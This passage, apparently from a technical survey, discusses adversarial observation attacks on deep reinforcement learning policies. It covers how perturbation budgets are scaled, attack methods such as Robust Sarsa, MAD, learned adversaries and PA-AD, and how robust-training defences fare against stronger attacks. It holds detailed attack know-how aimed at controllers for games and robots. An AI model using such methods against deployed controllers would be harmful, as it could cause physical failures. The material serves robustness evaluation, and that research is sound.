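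This separates two causes of lost return. If the attack erases an enemy from the only image the policy receives, no policy could react to that enemy. But a white ball on a dark background keeps nearly all its contrast at 5/255, so a policy that misses it does so because the network is too sensitive to small changes. A game with faint objects can therefore lose as much return as a game with bright ones for a different reason, and robust training could only fix the network's sensitivity.

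Size matters as well. Erasing an object that covers $n$ pixels takes a perturbation of L2 size $c\sqrt{n}$, while a perturbation of the whole frame can reach $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. The ratio between them is

$$\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{d}}{c\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\epsilon}{c}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} .$$

With a budget of 1/255 in an 84 × 84 frame, the ratio is 0.27 for a ball of four pixels with a contrast of 0.6, and 0.055 for an object of 100 pixels with the same contrast. Doubling the resolution in both directions doubles the largest L2 size but leaves the ratio unchanged, because $d$ and $n$ are both multiplied by four. The sizes in the table above therefore overstate the advantage that higher resolution gives an attacker. For a network that responded only to the object's own pixels, the ratio would be $\epsilon/c$, whatever the size of the frame.

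Preprocessing changes the contrast before the attack begins. Shrinking an Atari frame from 210 × 160 to 84 × 84 by averaging makes each new pixel cover about 4.8 old ones. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a single white pixel on a black background becomes a gray pixel of about 0.21. A budget of 0.01 therefore rises from 1% of the contrast to about 5%.

Converting a frame to grey can remove the contrast between two colours. The standard formula weights red by 0.299, green by 0.587 and blue by 0.114. Pure red therefore becomes a grey of 0.30, and so does green at about half its full brightness, so a red object on that green background becomes invisible. The weights also limit an attacker who perturbs the colour frame before the conversion. Changing all three channels by $\epsilon$ changes the grey value by $\epsilon$, but changing only blue by $\epsilon$ changes it by about $\epsilon/9$.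 Procgen policies receive the three channels separately, so an attacker can alter an object's hue as well as its brightness.

### Normalised robot observations

The joint angles and velocities that a simulated robot observes may differ in typical size by orders of magnitude. Zhang and colleagues apply the L-infinity limit to normalised observations in their MuJoCo experiments. Normalisation usually means subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If that is what they did, a budget of 0.05 allows each entry to move by up to 5% of its standard deviation, and a budget of 1.5 by up to 1.5 standard deviations.

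One of their experiments uses deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm whose policy outputs one continuous action instead of a probability for each action. They trained 11 policies in each environment and reported the one with the median return under the strongest attack. The table shows their ordinary DDPG policies. The observation lengths come from the standard environments, and the L2 sizes follow from them.

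| Environment | Numbers observed | $\epsilon$ | Largest L2 size | Clean return | Return under strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 1,870 | 790 |
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 0.25 | 3,302 | 606 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 1,487 | 142 |
| InvertedPendulum | 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1,000 | 92 |
| Reacher | 11 | 1.5 | 5.0 | −4.4 | −27.9 |

Hopper has the largest return loss, at 2,696, followed by Ant, Walker2d, InvertedPendulum and Reacher, at 23.5. Reacher's small loss doesn't show that its policy is the most robust, because its rewards are also small. In Reacher, an arm has to bring its fingertip to a target, and the reward is a small negative number that depends mainly on the remaining distance. InvertedPendulum gives one point for every step that a pole stays upright, up to 1,000, so a policy that scores 92 has failed almost at once. Its return loss is still smaller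 than that of Walker2d, where the policy kept more than 40% of its return.

Rescaling the returns would correct for the reward units but not for the budgets, which differ by a factor of 30 between Walker2d and Reacher. The Walker2d policy may have kept more of its return than the Ant policy because it was more robust, or because its attacker could change each observation entry only a quarter as much. Dividing each loss by its $\epsilon$ doesn't show which explanation is right, because return needn't fall in proportion to the budget. For example, a walking robot may compensate for small errors but fall after a slightly larger one. The ranking shows only how much each policy lost at the budget that Zhang and colleagues chose for it.

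Comparisons within one environment are much safer. For Ant, DDPG was also trained with a penalty on how much the action changes when the observation is perturbed. With one version of this method, the return under the strongest attack at a budget of 0.2 rose from 142 to 2,007. The difference can't come from the reward units or the stated budget, which are the same for both policies.

Equal budgets also allow disturbances of different sizes in environments with different numbers of observation entries. Zhang and colleagues used 0.075 for both Hopper and Humanoid in their PPO experiments. This allows a maximum L2 size of 0.25 across Hopper's 11 entries and 1.45 across Humanoid's 376. Their ordinary Humanoid policy's score fell from 5,271 to 884 under the strongest attack, a somewhat larger proportional drop than Hopper's. Testing a single budget can't show whether Humanoid is more fragile or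 its attacker simply had more entries to use.

Normalisation can make the same budget allow different errors for two policies in one environment. Programs often compute the standard deviations from the states that a policy visits during training. If knee velocity has a standard deviation of 2 radians per second for a cautious walker and 4 for a fast one, a budget of 0.05 allows an error of 0.1 radians per second for the first and 0.2 for the second. Using one fixed set of means and standard deviations for all the policies compared avoids this.

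### Budgets in raw coordinates

The alternative is to limit the perturbation before normalisation. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for controllers that have to collect reward while keeping a separate safety cost low. It limits the change to each raw coordinate, and notes that this makes budgets specific to the environment. The budgets were 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 for three tasks with simulated cars and drones, 0.01 to 0.05 for a fourth, and 0.003 to 0.007 for the driving simulator MetaDrive.

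Raw budgets don't depend on a policy's training history, so two controllers for the same task face the same physical disturbance. But within one observation, a single $\epsilon$ may be measured in metres for one entry, metres per second for another and radians for a third. If a position is recorded in centimetres instead of metres, the same $\epsilon$ allows a disturbance only a hundredth as large for that entry.

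Comparisons between tasks also depend on the chosen budget. In CarCircle, the safety cost counts steps on which the car is beyond a boundary. In CarRun, it counts steps on which the car leaves a corridor or exceeds a speed limit. Both tasks last at most 300 steps. At a budget of 0.05, the attack by Fan and colleagues produced a mean cost of 80.6 in CarCircle and 1.9 in CarRun. At 0.20, the mean costs were 124.8 in CarCircle and 256.6 in CarRun. CarCircle appears far more vulnerable at the smaller budget and CarRun about twice as vulnerable at the larger one, so neither budget alone is enough to rank the two tasks.

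They also chose the range of budgets for DroneCircle partly based on the results. They show results only for budgets up to 0.05, the range over which the total cost rises with the budget. At larger budgets, more episodes end early, which lowers the total cost even though the cost per step keeps rising. The four simulated robot tasks therefore don't all use the same budgets, and the differences reflect how the controller responds as well as the units of its sensors.

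Fan and colleagues' test on a physical robot shows that whether an observation is "raw" can depend on how the term is defined. A separate network compresses the robot's camera image to 128 numbers, and the controller receives these together with the measured forward speed and turning rate. They perturbed each of these 130 numbers by up to 0.1. If the speed is in metres per second, 0.1 is more than a quarter of the robot's speed limit of 0.36. For the 128 compressed numbers, 0.1 has no physical unit, and we can't tell from it how much the camera image would have to change, or whether any change to the image could produce the perturbed numbers.

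Even so, the budget allows a fair comparison of perturbations on this robot. With a budget of 0.1, the attack drove the robot off the track in 17 of 19 runs, while uniform random noise with the same limit did so in none of five. Comparing this robot with another would require converting the budget into a quantity common to both, and several have been proposed.

### Scaling by the spread of each entry

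The simplest proposal gives each entry $i$ its own limit, proportional to its standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$|\hat s_i - s_i| \le k\,\sigma_i .$$

The same $k$ now gives the same result in metres and centimetres, because $\sigma_i$ scales with the unit. Applying the limit to normalised observations is equivalent if the normalisation divides by the standard deviation.

Setting the budget to $k$ standard deviations of each observation removes the units, but the standard deviation depends on the policy, which makes it the wrong scale for some purposes. A good controller keeps a balancing pole almost vertical, so the pole's angle has a smaller standard deviation than under a poor controller that lets it swing. At the same $k$, the good controller therefore faces a smaller physical error. Taking the standard deviations from one shared set of recordings prevents this, but someone has to decide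 which recordings count as normal operation.

An entry's spread also may not reflect how accurately the policy needs to know it. A robot's horizontal position may vary by many metres without affecting its balance, while an error of a few degrees in its body angle makes it fall. A budget of 0.05 standard deviations could then be harmless when applied to position but large enough to cause a fall when applied to angle. Nearly constant entries are also a problem because their standard deviation can depend on a few brief peaks. For example, a foot's contact force may be zero except when the foot lands.

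Work on policy smoothing, which adds random noise to every observation to obtain a guarantee, uses another ratio. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) uses a lower bound on the return that depends on an attacker's episode-wide L2 budget $\tau$ only through $\tau/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ here is the standard deviation of the added noise. Converting pixels from 0–1 to 0–255 multiplies both $\tau$ and $\sigma$ by 255, so the ratio doesn't change. But the defender chooses $\sigma$, so a ratio of 1 can mean an attack of size 0.1 against noise of 0.1 or an attack of size 1 against noise of 1. The stronger noise will usually reduce the return more, even without an attack. The ratio is useful for calculating a guarantee, but comparing two disturbances still requires $\tau$ and its units.

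### Scaling by perceptual similarity

For images, a further option is to measure how different two frames look. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, uses LPIPS, a distance designed to match human judgements of similarity. It feeds both frames to an image network and compares the network's internal activations:

$$d(s, \hat s) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \bigl\| w_l \odot \bigl(y^l_{s,hw} - y^l_{\hat s,hw}\bigr) \bigr\|_2^2 .$$

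Here $y^l_{s,hw}$ is the list of normalised activations in layer $l$ at position $(h,w)$, $w_l$ contains a fixed weight for each feature, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width. The distance averages the squared differences over positions in each layer, then sums these averages across layers.

Shifting the whole picture by one pixel shows why such a measure is attractive. Where a white ball meets a black background, the shift turns some pixels from black to white, so its L-infinity size is 1, the largest possible, even though a person would barely notice it. Korkmaz tested shifts, rotations, blurring and similar changes on Atari policies and compared them with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the action. The table shows the LPIPS distances and resulting scores for two games. Without perturbation, the score in Pong is close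 to 21.

| Change to the frame | LPIPS, Pong | Score, Pong | LPIPS, JamesBond | Score, JamesBond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.61 | −20.8 | 0.26 | 285 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.22 | −21.0 | 0.011 | 45 |
| Blurring | 0.035 | −21.0 | 0.071 | 190 |
| Rotation | 0.10 | −20.6 | 0.028 | 190 |
| Shift | 0.25 | −21.0 | 0.065 | 70 |
| Change of perspective | 0.014 | −20.9 | 0.012 | 75 |

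All the simple changes had a smaller LPIPS distance from the clean frame than the attack did, and they did about as much damage or more. An attack that minimises a norm therefore doesn't necessarily find the change that looks smallest. These results support the argument that a small norm budget excludes many changes a person would call minor.

Korkmaz's figures don't establish LPIPS as a common scale for different games. The distance averages over the whole image, so it may barely increase when a small ball disappears, even though that is the change that matters most in Pong. Its designers also fitted it to human judgements of ordinary photographs, which look very different from the flat shapes on an Atari screen. Korkmaz chose the strength of each change separately for each game, with rotations from 1.4 to 5 degrees, so the figures don't compare games at equal distances.

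Korkmaz's brightness settings cast doubt on whether LPIPS distance measures how visible a change is to people. In Riverraid, Korkmaz multiplied each pixel by 2.4 and subtracted 275. If pixels run from 0 to 255 and the program clips the result, every pixel below 115 turns black. The LPIPS distance was 0.21, less than the 0.27 of the Carlini–Wagner attack on the same game, yet a person is unlikely to find the brightness change less visible. LPIPS may well be a better guide than a norm for shifts and rotations, but a threshold such as 0.2 would need checking against human observers for each game. LPIPS has no meaning for joint angles and velocities.

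### Scaling by sensor error

A budget can also come from the equipment. Zhang and colleagues describe the set of allowed perturbations as specific to the task and give bounded sensor errors as an example. If a joint sensor is accurate to one degree and a speed sensor to 0.1 metres per second, each entry gets that limit:

$$|\hat s_i - s_i| \le e_i ,$$

where $e_i$ is the largest error of sensor $i$. In a normalised observation, the limit becomes $e_i/\sigma_i$. An angle with a standard deviation of 0.3 radians and an error of one degree, or 0.0175 radians, gets a normalised limit of 0.058. If its velocity has a standard deviation of 4 radians per second and an error of 0.04, the limit is 0.01. A single budget of 0.05 would give the attacker slightly too little freedom over the angle and five times too much over the velocity.

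Matching the budget to the errors a robot will actually meet is the clearest choice for deciding whether that robot is safe with its given sensors. Two robots would then have different numerical budgets by design, and comparing them means comparing complete systems of sensors and policy. A robot with an excellent camera and a sensitive policy may do better than one with a poor camera and a more robust policy.

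Most benchmarks have no real sensor error on which to base a budget, because Atari and MuJoCo have no physical sensors. An experimenter could borrow the specifications of a real camera or joint sensor, but the result would then depend on which one. The worst perturbation may also differ from real sensor error, because it may require every sensor to be wrong by its maximum amount at once, each in the most harmful direction, with a new combination at every step. Real errors can be persistent, as when a sensor reads one degree too high all day, or shared, as when vibration disturbs several sensors together. A budget that lets each sensor err by up to its maximum includes those cases along with many that would practically never occur, so the worst-case return within it may be far lower than the return under any realistic fault.

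### Scaling by the return that remains achievable

All these scales measure the change to the observation. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) instead set the strength of an attack by what a policy can still achieve under it. In their example, a robot may recover from a strongly distorted observation in open terrain, but the same distortion on a narrow bridge can make crossing impossible for any policy. A fixed $\epsilon$ is then too weak in open terrain and too strong on the bridge.

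Their definition uses the expected return of the best policy adapted to an attack. For a state $s$ and action $a$, let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the best return without an attack and $Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)$ the best return against the strongest attack within a maximum radius. An attack $\xi$ is *α-reward-preserving* if

$$Q^*_{\xi}(s,a) \ge Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(Q^*(s,a) - Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\bigr).$$

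If the two returns are 100 and 20, an attack with $\alpha = 0.6$ must leave a return of at least $20 + 0.6 \times 80 = 68$ achievable. At $\alpha = 0$, the attacker may use the full radius. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the return that must remain achievable approaches 100. Because $\alpha$ has no units, one could in principle set it to 0.6 for Pong, Walker2d and a real robot and call the attacks equally severe.

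Nobody can compute the best adapted policy for a realistic task, so Schott and colleagues approximate it. They train a network to estimate the return a reference policy would obtain under a perturbation of a given size. At each step, the procedure checks 40 sizes, starting at the maximum radius and shrinking by a quarter each time, and finds the largest one that the network estimates to be acceptable. They tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with L2 perturbations up to 0.3. For a fixed policy, lower values of $\alpha$ led to larger perturbations and lower returns, as intended.

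However, this has several weaknesses as a common scale. The strongest attack in the definition still depends on a maximum radius, which needs a norm and units like any other budget. That dependence disappears if the radius is so large that increasing it no longer reduces $Q^*_{\text{worst}}$. An attacker with no limit can show the same image at every step, so $Q^*_{\text{worst}}$ is then the best return possible without using the observations. This return would be a natural zero point for every task, but it involves perturbations far outside the small range, and Schott and colleagues got their best training results with a maximum radius of only 0.3 in the definition.

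The theoretical definition refers to the best possible policy, so a tested policy can do much worse than the 68 in the example, and the gap would measure its lack of robustness. But the experiment on a fixed policy used the tested policy itself as the reference. This also makes the procedure somewhat circular, because it chooses perturbations according to how well that policy copes with them. A more robust policy gets larger perturbations, so it may end with a similar share of its return as a fragile one. The informative result is then the size of the perturbation, which brings back the original problem of units.

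Schott and colleagues designed the method for training, where a policy can't learn if attacks are too strong, and the evidence for that use is better. They plotted return against fixed L2 perturbation sizes for their HalfCheetah policies. At every test size, including zero, a policy trained with $\alpha = 0.6$ collected more return than policies trained with random perturbation sizes.

### What to state with epsilon

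None of these scales makes budgets comparable across all environments, so a paper needs to give enough detail for readers to convert its budget to another scale. For images, it needs to give the range of the pixel values when the attacker changes them, any mean and standard deviation that the network applies afterwards, and the width, height, number of channels and number of stacked frames. It also needs to give the order of the processing steps, including where the perturbation is added. For an Atari experiment, this statement would be enough: "L-infinity, $\epsilon = 1/255$ on pixels from 0 to 1; input of four 84 × 84 grey frames; perturbation added after resizing; result clipped to the range 0 to 1 and not rounded."

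For vector observations, a short table can list each entry's physical unit, mean, standard deviation, and the largest change the budget allows in that unit. The paper should say which recordings the standard deviations come from and whether all policies used the same ones. Where a separate network compresses the observation first, as in the robot experiment by Fan and colleagues, reporting the normal range of each compressed number lets readers judge whether 0.1 is a large change, but another laboratory would need the compressing network to repeat the test.

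Published code can supply much of this. Zhang and colleagues released their programs and trained policies, so a reader can look there for the constants behind a budget of 0.05 for Walker2d. Multiplying that budget by each of the 17 standard deviations gives 17 physical limits, which anyone can apply to a policy that uses a different normalisation.

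## Return loss under attack

Let $J(\pi)$ be the clean return of a policy $\pi$, and let $J(\pi,\nu)$ be its return under attack, the average when adversary $\nu$ perturbs its observations within a stated budget. In this notation, the return loss is

$$L(\pi,\nu) = J(\pi) - J(\pi,\nu).$$

The worst-case return is the minimum over every adversary that stays within the budget, so no single adversary can go below it:

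$$J_{\text{worst}}(\pi) = \min_{\nu'} J(\pi,\nu') \le J(\pi,\nu).$$

Apart from sampling error, return under attack is therefore an upper bound on worst-case return, and return loss is a lower bound on worst-case loss. A large loss shows that the policy is vulnerable, because the experimenter has found perturbations that cause it. A small loss may mean either that the policy is robust or that the attack is weak. The bound is exact only when the return reaches the lowest value the task allows, such as −21 in Pong.

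Sampling error matters most when the loss is small. For the ordinary Hopper policy that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2020, the average return over 50 episodes was 253 lower with random noise, but returns varied so much between episodes that this difference has a standard error of about 123. This is only moderately strong evidence that random noise hurt the policy at all.

Choosing the most damaging of many attacks introduces a bias in the other direction. Suppose 100 adversaries are equally strong, and the average return measured under each has a standard error of 30. The lowest of the 100 averages will typically be about 75 below the true value. Running the selected adversary again on new episodes removes this bias.

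### Attacks that treat each step separately

The simplest attacks choose a perturbation for the current step without planning for later ones. They differ in what they optimise.

Random noise optimises nothing. The *critic attack*, which Pattanaik and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses a critic, a network that estimates Q-values. It searches for an observation $\hat s$ that leads the policy to an action with a low Q-value in the true state $s$:

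$$\min_{\hat s \in B(s)} Q(s, \pi(\hat s)).$$

The true state has to stay in the first position because the perturbation doesn't change it. The original attack computed its gradient with the perturbed state in both positions, and Zhang and colleagues found that correcting this made the attack more successful.

PPO learns a value $V(s)$ for each state but no Q-values, so the attack on PPO policies searched for the observation with the lowest $V(\hat s)$ instead. This is a poor substitute because the policy's response to a low-value observation could still be right for the true state. In Pong, for example, the attack might show the policy a screen on which the point is almost lost, but the policy's response could still be the right move for the real ball. On Humanoid, the average return under this attack was 5,495, higher than the 5,271 without it.

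The *maximal action difference* (MAD) attack ignores reward and looks for the observation that changes the policy's output most. It measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. PPO's policies for MuJoCo output the mean $\mu(s)$ of a normal distribution over actions, with a covariance $\Sigma$ that doesn't depend on the state. In this case the attack maximises

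$$\bigl(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\bigr)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \bigl(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\bigr).$$

At $\hat s = s$, this expression and its gradient are both zero, so ordinary gradient steps would never leave the starting point. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to each step.

The *Robust Sarsa* (RS) attack returns to the critic attack's objective but trains a new critic for the purpose. The experimenter runs the finished policy, records what happens and fits a network $Q$ to the recorded steps by minimising

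$$\sum_i \bigl[r_i + \gamma Q(s'_i,a'_i) - Q(s_i,a_i)\bigr]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat a \in B(a_i)} \bigl(Q(s_i,\hat a) - Q(s_i,a_i)\bigr)^2 .$$

The first sum makes each Q-value agree with the reward received plus the discounted Q-value of the next step. The second sum penalises the critic if its estimate changes sharply when the action changes slightly. Without this penalty, the critic may have steep slopes that don't reflect real differences in return, and an attack that follows them does little to lower the return.

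Including the penalty in the attack's critic can greatly change the measured return. On InvertedPendulum, an ordinary DDPG policy kept all 1,000 points when the critic lacked the penalty, but only 92 when the critic included it. On Hopper, the ordinary PPO policy's return was 2,757 without the penalty and 779 with it. (The table with this comparison gives the Hopper budget as 0.05, but its result for the full attack is identical to the one reported elsewhere at 0.075.) On Humanoid, however, the critic without the penalty produced the lower return, 716 against 1,036.

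Finally, Zhang and colleagues combined RS and MAD by minimising a weighted sum of the critic's estimate and the negative action difference. They tried several weights and reported the lowest return. These are their 2020 results for the ordinary PPO policy on Hopper, with a budget of 0.075 on normalised observations and 50 episodes per attack:

| Attack | What it optimises | Return | Return loss |
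|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3,168 | – |
| Random noise | Nothing | 2,915 | 253 |
| Critic | Low estimated value of the observation shown | 1,799 | 1,369 |
| MAD | Large change in the action | 1,505 | 1,663 |
| RS | Low estimated return from the action taken | 779 | 2,389 |
| RS and MAD combined | Both of the above | 734 | 2,434 |

With the same policy and budget in every row, the largest loss is almost ten times the smallest. The ranking of attacks also varies between tasks. On Walker2d, MAD did almost no damage, while RS removed most of the return.

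Running an attack for more steps doesn't make up for an unsuitable objective. Zhang and colleagues increased PGD from 10 steps to 50 against their most robust Atari policies, and returns didn't fall any further. This is good evidence that 10 steps were enough to maximise PGD's loss, but it doesn't rule out a stronger attack, because that loss doesn't take reward into account.

### Why the best adversary has to plan

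The RS critic learns from episodes without an attack, so its Q-values estimate the return if the policy sees correct observations from the next step onwards. An attacker who plans to keep perturbing observations needs an estimate of the return under continued attack.

Suppose a walking robot can expect a return of 100 from its current position. One perturbation makes it stumble, which lowers the expected return to 80 if the attack then stops and to 70 if it continues. Another makes it step towards a ledge. If the attack then stops, the robot steps back and still collects 95, but one more perturbed observation would send it over the edge and leave it with 5. The RS attack chooses the stumble because 80 is less than 95, while the best adversary chooses the step towards the ledge because it can continue the attack and reduce the return to 5 instead of 70.

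Finding that adversary is itself a reinforcement learning problem. With the tested policy fixed, Zhang and colleagues build a new Markov decision process in which the adversary is the learner. It has the same states as the original. The adversary's action is the observation $\hat s$ that it shows, its reward is the negative of the policy's reward, and the next state follows the probabilities

$$\hat p(s' \mid s,\hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\, p(s' \mid s,a).$$

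The policy becomes part of the adversary's environment. The adversary shows an observation, the policy acts on it, and the action changes the true state. The adversary strategy that earns the most reward for the adversary is the worst possible attack on the policy.

The earlier equation for the worst-case value $\tilde V$ is the Bellman equation of this process, and repeated updates converge because each one is a *contraction*. Take two guesses $V_1$ and $V_2$ that differ by at most $D$ in any state, and apply the right-hand side of the equation to both. For any one displayed observation, the rewards are the same and cancel, so the results differ by at most $\gamma D$. Choosing the worst observation for each guess can't widen this gap, because the same observations are available in both cases. Therefore

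$$\|\mathcal{L}V_1 - \mathcal{L}V_2\|_\infty \le \gamma\, \|V_1 - V_2\|_\infty ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ stands for one update of every state. At $\gamma = 0.99$, each update removes at least 1% of the remaining error, so reducing an error of 100 to less than 1 takes at most 459 updates. With images, the obstacle is the search that each update requires.

The proof applies to policies that act on the current observation alone. If a policy has memory, the state of the adversary's process must include the memory's contents. An adversary that sees only the current state of the game may miss the strongest attack.

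### Learned adversaries

Because the adversary's task is an ordinary decision process, standard training algorithms can find an approximate solution. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train a second neural network as the adversary. This network receives the true state and outputs a perturbation, which the program clips to the budget. The adversary's reward at each step is the negative of the policy's. The attack needs no access to the policy's weights, because it only has to run the policy and observe the results. Zhang, Chen and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing the attack, since a trained network only approximates the best adversary.

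The learned adversary caused a kind of failure that the RS attack did not. HalfCheetah and Ant, a four-legged robot, earn reward mainly by moving forwards. Under the RS attack they mostly stopped moving, and their returns fell to less than a tenth of the clean value. The learned adversary made them run backwards, which produced negative returns, so a return close to zero was not the worst case.

Learning an adversary is much harder when the observations are images. For an 84 × 84 frame, the adversary must choose 7,056 numbers at every step and discover by trial and error which combinations do harm. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) divides this work between two components in a method called PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director). The "director" learns to choose how the policy's behaviour should change. The "actor", which is not learned, uses the policy's gradients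 to find a perturbation within the budget that produces this change.

In an Atari game with a deterministic policy, the director simply names one of at most 18 joystick actions. The actor then looks for the perturbation that raises the policy's preference for this action as far as possible above its preference for any other:

$$\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \Bigl( \pi(\hat a \mid \hat s) - \max_{a \ne \hat a} \pi(a \mid \hat s) \Bigr),$$

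where $\hat a$ is the named action. For a policy with random actions, the director instead chooses a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues prove that some optimal attack always consists of such maximal shifts, so the director can ignore smaller ones. The division therefore still allows the strongest attack in principle, provided that the director learns the best choices and the actor solves its own problem exactly. In practice both only approximate their solutions. PA-AD also needs the policy's weights, which the 2021 attack by Zhang and colleagues does not.

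Sun and colleagues compared the attacks on Atari policies over 1,000 episodes each, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The table shows four of their DQN results. "Best action" uses Huang and colleagues' objective of lowering the probability of the policy's preferred action. "Lowest Q" steers the policy towards the action its own network gives the lowest Q-value.

| Game | $\epsilon$ | Clean | Best action | Lowest Q | MAD | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
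|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | 14 | 15 | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 88 | 95 | 94 | 19 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 15 | 22 | 34 | 9 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 36,074 | 43,615 | 0 |

PA-AD produced the lowest return in all 13 Atari tests. The learned adversary that was so effective on MuJoCo did almost no damage to the Pong policy, although it trained for as many steps as PA-AD. In principle it can learn the best possible attack, but it didn't do so in that number of steps. Using it alone would have suggested that the policy was almost perfectly robust at a perturbation budget where the policy can lose every point.

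The budgets in this table are also tiny. The Pong budget of 0.0002 is a twentieth of a grey level, so this result depends on unrounded input, as does Huang and colleagues' result at 0.001.

On MuJoCo, the comparison covered ordinary PPO policies over 50 episodes:

| Environment | $\epsilon$ | Clean | Random noise | MAD | RS | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
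| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Hopper's lowest known return at this budget fell from 734 in 2020 to 636 and then 160 in 2021. On HalfCheetah, the older learned adversary reduced the return further than PA-AD did, so even PA-AD's result is only an upper bound on the lowest return an attack can achieve. PA-AD's advantage over that adversary is largest on Ant, where the attacker controls 111 observation entries, compared with 11 or 17 in the other environments.

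The random-noise result for Hopper needs some caution because the return under noise is now 2,101, compared with 2,915 in the 2020 study, even though the clean average and the budget match. The difference is about 5.5 standard errors, too large to plausibly be due to chance, so the two tests must have differed in some way. Even for random noise, the name and budget don't fully specify the attack.

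Papers from 2026 still use attacks of very different strengths. Qiao and colleagues tested planning controllers with random noise, while Fan and colleagues used an attack that drove their robot off the track. That robot's controller would have looked safe if tested with noise alone.

### Defences that stronger attacks weakened

Attack strength matters most in claims about robust training, because a defence may work against the attacks used to evaluate it and fail against a stronger one. SA-PPO, a defence that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020, adds a penalty to PPO for changes in the action when the observation changes within the budget. ATLA, from the 2021 paper, alternates between training the policy and training an adversary against it. Its most robust version, called ATLA-PPO here, also gives the policy memory and adds a penalty similar to SA-PPO's.

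Zhang and colleagues evaluated ATLA more thoroughly than is usual, testing each policy with six types of attack, including hundreds of separate adversaries, and reporting its lowest return. Sun and colleagues then applied PA-AD to both defences. They also trained a new defence, PA-ATLA, which keeps ATLA's alternating training but uses PA-AD as the adversary.

| Policy | Walker2d, learned adversary | Walker2d, PA-AD | Ant, learned adversary | Ant, PA-AD |
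|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 1,086 | 804 | −872 | −2,580 |
| SA-PPO | 2,908 | 1,042 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| ATLA-PPO | 3,663 | 1,224 | 3,765 | 220 |
| PA-ATLA-PPO | 3,450 | 2,248 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

On Ant, the SA-PPO policy ran backwards under PA-AD. Under earlier attacks, it had kept more than half of its clean return of 4,292, while the ordinary PPO policy ran backwards. On Walker2d, SA-PPO's return exceeded ordinary PPO's by 1,822 under the learned adversary but by only 238 under PA-AD. Tests with hundreds of adversaries of the older types had not revealed these weaknesses.

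SA-PPO and ATLA-PPO still earned higher returns than ordinary PPO under PA-AD in all four environments that Sun and colleagues tested. On HalfCheetah, SA-PPO kept a return of 2,512 and ATLA-PPO 2,576, while ordinary PPO's return was negative. The earlier evaluations correctly found that these defences helped, but greatly overstated the return they would preserve in the worst case.

The same caution applies to PA-ATLA, which was trained against PA-AD, the attack that produced its most impressive results. On Hopper its return was 2,521 under PA-AD but only 1,529 under the older learned adversary. Its lowest known return was still 297 higher than ATLA-PPO's 1,232, but a test with PA-AD alone would have shown an advantage of 1,289. A defence can become specialised against the attack used in its training, so the test needs to include other attacks.

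Sun and colleagues also rank the defences by their average return across five attacks. This average doesn't estimate the worst case, and adding a harmless attack to the set raises it even if the policy is unchanged. If the attacker can choose the method, the lowest return is the relevant figure. On Walker2d, SA-PPO has a higher average return than ATLA-PPO (3,259 against 3,178) but a lower minimum (1,042 against 1,224).

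The choice of attack can also affect conclusions about a task. Oikarinen and colleagues described HalfCheetah as naturally robust up to a budget of 0.075 because MAD, which doesn't search for harmful actions, lowered an ordinary PPO policy's return only from 5,566 to 5,179. At twice that budget, MAD reduced the return of the ordinary policy in the table above to 1,836, while the learned adversary reduced it to −660. The policy Oikarinen and colleagues tested may well be robust at 0.075, but showing this would require a stronger attack.

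Oikarinen and colleagues tested their own robustly trained policies against an attack that uses a learned model of the robot's movements to predict three steps ahead. The attack chooses the perturbation that makes the robot deviate most from its expected path. At a budget of 0.075, it left a return of 4,383 on HalfCheetah and 3,439 on Hopper, compared with 4,480 and 3,252 under MAD. Planning ahead brought little benefit, probably because the objective was still deviation rather than failure. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest designing an objective that makes the robot fail.

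### Returns that rise under attack

A policy sometimes scores higher under attack than without one. Oikarinen and colleagues trained a DQN policy, RADIAL-DQN, with their robust training method RADIAL. On Freeway, it averaged 33.2 with clean observations, 33.35 under PGD at 1/255 and 33.4 at 3/255, but only 29.1 at 5/255.

Their explanation is that PGD is designed only to change the policy's action, and if the original action wasn't the best one, the replacement may be better. This is possible, but the Freeway result is weak evidence for it. Each average comes from 20 episodes, and the rise from 33.2 to 33.4 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.23.

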